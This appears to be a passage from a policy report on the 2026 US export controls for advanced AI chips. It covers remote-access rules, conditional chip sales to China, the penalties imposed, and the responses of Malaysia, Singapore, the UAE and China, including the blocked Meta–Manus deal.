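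BIS also may not have had the power to issue all of the new rule. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS presents the rule as a logical extension of existing chip controls, needed to stop adversaries from using rented computing power for weapons development or cyberattacks. That rationale does not identify any law that gives BIS this power. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant the power explicitly. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law by 18 November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

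The legal doubt may have little practical effect at first. Nvidia has a strong reason to comply, and so does a host that needs its next generation of chips, even if the host's lawyers doubt the rule is valid. A host that depends on Chinese tenants and doesn't plan to expand has more reason to fight the rule.

### Chips sold to China under conditions

While it was tightening access abroad, the US government opened a legal route for selling advanced chips to China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency reviews applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China case by case. An independent American laboratory has to test the product first. Shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.

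The Chinese buyer must also screen its remote users to keep out unauthorised parties. *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that exporters must give BIS a list of intended remote users located in China, Russia, Iran and five other countries, or with parent companies there, and verify limits on the transfer of model weights. These conditions would be hard to enforce. An inspector can count chips, but weights can leave a Chinese data centre over an ordinary internet connection, and American officials can't search the building without China's consent.

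The policies are difficult to reconcile. An H200 has the same performance rating as an H100, so a Chinese company could be allowed to buy thousands of H200s for use in Shanghai while a Malaysian host would need permission to rent the same company 758. The chips in Malaysia would be easier to inspect and cut off. The November rule makes more sense as a way for BIS to decide how much computing power China gets from every source than as a way to keep the chips out of China's control.

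### Penalties and the people who impose them

BIS has shown that it can punish large companies for sales made outside the United States. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) reports that Bosch, the German engineering company, sold Huawei and its affiliates about $72 million of sensors and car software between 2020 and 2024. The foreign direct product rule covered the goods even though Bosch made them outside the United States. Bosch reported the violations itself and agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million, half the value of the sales.

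Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-making equipment, paid far more. In 2021 and 2022 it shipped equipment worth about $126 million to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and then to a blacklisted Chinese company, without a licence. In February 2026 BIS fined it $252 million, the second-largest penalty in the agency's history. The fine was twice the value of the goods, the maximum the law allows.

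How well such fines deter others depends on how likely violators are to have to pay them. Suppose a dealer earns a profit equal to 40% of a sale. A fine of twice the sale's value outweighs that profit, on average, only if the chance of paying it is above 20%. For a fine of half the value, the chance would have to be above 80%. This calculation leaves out prison, blacklisting and legal costs, which may deter a company like Bosch more than the fine. It also assumes that the dealer can pay, whereas a front company with an empty bank account has little to lose from a fine of any size.

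BIS also has to find the violation. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security noted that the agency had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). If all were built, an officer visiting one every working day would need more than five months to see them all.

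Blacklisting has also been slow. Commerce had not added anyone to the Entity List for 13 months before it listed Megaspeed. Ten days before that listing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained about the delay. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule, according to BIS, which now has to process the applications.

The new rule partly makes up for this shortage of officials by moving the work to suppliers and hosts. Nvidia has far more staff than BIS and knows its customers better, but it earns money from every sale. The presumption of knowledge is meant to offset that incentive, but will do so only if BIS occasionally checks the files. The Chip Security Act, if Congress passes it with the defence package, would give officials more information about where chips are.

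### Singapore and Malaysia

Host governments can see information that American officials can't, such as customs records and company accounts, but they have mixed motives. Singapore's position as a trading centre depends on its reputation for following rules. When the Megaspeed affair became a scandal, Singapore's authorities said they had received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts during a 2025 investigation of the company and others. If that is right, American officials were responsible for part of the delay.

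Malaysia had fewer rules and more data centre business at risk. It doesn't require a licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to send American ones out of the country. Data centres did not have to tell the government who their users were, and many had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Industry sources told The Straits Times that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Running 758 H100s takes only about one megawatt, including cooling. But much of Malaysia's capacity is for ordinary cloud services, so these figures don't show how many chips the new rule affects.

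The Malaysian government's response changed quickly in November 2026. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was neither credible evidence nor a formal foreign request. Three days later his ministry stressed that nobody had cleared the company and that the ministry was checking customs records for re-exports. By late November the police were investigating, and the government had promised to tell data centre operators not to serve the blacklisted firms.

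Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said of the new American rule, "We will comply." The country's reliance on data centre investment helps to explain why. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that data centre and cloud projects made up 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 35% of the total. Losing access to Nvidia's chips would threaten much of this investment, while losing some Chinese tenants would cost less. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated a worst-case loss of 0.19 percentage points of economic growth in 2027, assuming six months of disruption and delays to a quarter of construction. Investors in the most exposed companies were more worried, and YTL Power, whose data centre business is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market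 value in a week.

Malaysia may find it hard to comply on time. The disclosure rules it has announced will cover only chips under US export controls. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the government does not expect to present its data centre bill to parliament until 2027. The ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers and was still waiting for Washington to clarify the rule. Companies that only provide space and power for other firms' servers may know even less about who uses those servers. American suppliers need this information now, and hosts have until mid-February to apply for licences.

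### The United Arab Emirates

The United States has treated the UAE much more favourably than Malaysia. In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, alongside close American allies, and gave its government and approved companies access to advanced chips without individual licences. BIS (2026) tied this to an AI agreement of May 2025. In return, the UAE repeated a promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American data centres, and committed to preventing diversion.

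Some Emirati companies had already turned away from China. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, G42, the country's leading AI company, had said it would remove Chinese equipment and sell its stakes in Chinese companies. A licence system had given Washington something to offer in exchange for such changes. But BIS also cited the UAE's military partnership and its support for an American operation in the Middle East, neither of which shows whether data centre operators in Abu Dhabi know who their customers are. The UAE's status is therefore weak evidence that it guards chips better than Malaysia does.

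Other host countries risk import restrictions if Washington decides that they tolerate evasion. BIS will also consider a country's own export controls and cooperation when it reviews applications for the five newly restricted destinations, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. This gives Malaysia a reason to finish its disclosure law, if better enforcement leads to more licences.

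### China's own controls and the case of Manus

China also claims authority over technology and companies that have left its territory. Its commerce ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that need an export licence. In 2020, while the United States was trying to force the sale of TikTok, the ministry added software that recommends content based on users' data. In October 2025, ten days after BIS issued the affiliates rule, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The requirement resembled the American foreign direct product rule, and Beijing suspended it as part of the trade truce.

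The truce also covers smaller measures. Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026) reports that in November 2026 China extended by two months its suspension of a ban on selling goods with military uses to 16 American organisations. Each government has thus turned some of its export controls into concessions it can withdraw at short notice.

Manus shows how China's rules can affect a company that moves abroad. Chinese engineers developed Manus, an AI agent that does tasks such as research and building websites. It ran partly on Anthropic's Claude. Its parent company moved its headquarters and key staff from China to Singapore in 2025, which made it easier to work with American investors and suppliers. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy the company for a reported $2 billion or more.

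China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would examine whether the deal complied with laws on technology exports and overseas investment. Officials reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country during the review. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to withdraw from it.

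After the company moved to Singapore, China could still act against its founders and claim an interest in technology developed on Chinese territory. American ownership tests depend on where a company's parent is headquartered, so moving the headquarters can in principle satisfy them. But a company that moves for this reason may provoke Beijing. Founders with family, staff or other businesses in China are especially exposed, while a shell company set up to rent chips has little that Beijing would want to keep.

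### Lost sales, resentment and Chinese suppliers

Chip companies argue that broad controls weaken the industry they are supposed to protect. Customers abroad account for 75% of American semiconductor sales, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2024), and this revenue pays for research. The figure covers all chips and all foreign markets, so it is weak evidence of how much the industry would lose without Chinese tenants in Malaysia. As long as advanced chips are scarce, Nvidia can also sell many of the chips that controls block to other customers. BIS evidently thought they were scarce in January 2026, since it required exporters to show that sales to China would not reduce the supply for American customers. The companies' objection will become stronger if supply catches up with demand.

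Friendly countries have reasons to resent the November rule. Microsoft can receive chips at a data centre in Malaysia without a licence as long as the supplier files monthly reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. An American headquarters does not guarantee honesty, since the people accused of diverting chips have included the owners of a Florida front company and an executive at Super Micro, though a defender of the exception could argue that American authorities can investigate and prosecute an American company more easily. The rule also affects Israel, where chip designers cannot qualify for "authorized" status. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for those that BIS has not already approved.

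Chinese developers that can't rent Nvidia chips have more reason to buy from Huawei, and host countries may want a supplier that Washington can't cut off. For now, Huawei makes too few chips to replace much of what Nvidia sells. Switching would also be legally risky for hosts, because BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world "risks violating" American rules. The danger is greater over several years, because each Chinese developer that adapts its software to Huawei's chips makes it easier for the next one to do so. If Washington later relaxed the controls, Nvidia might not win those customers back.
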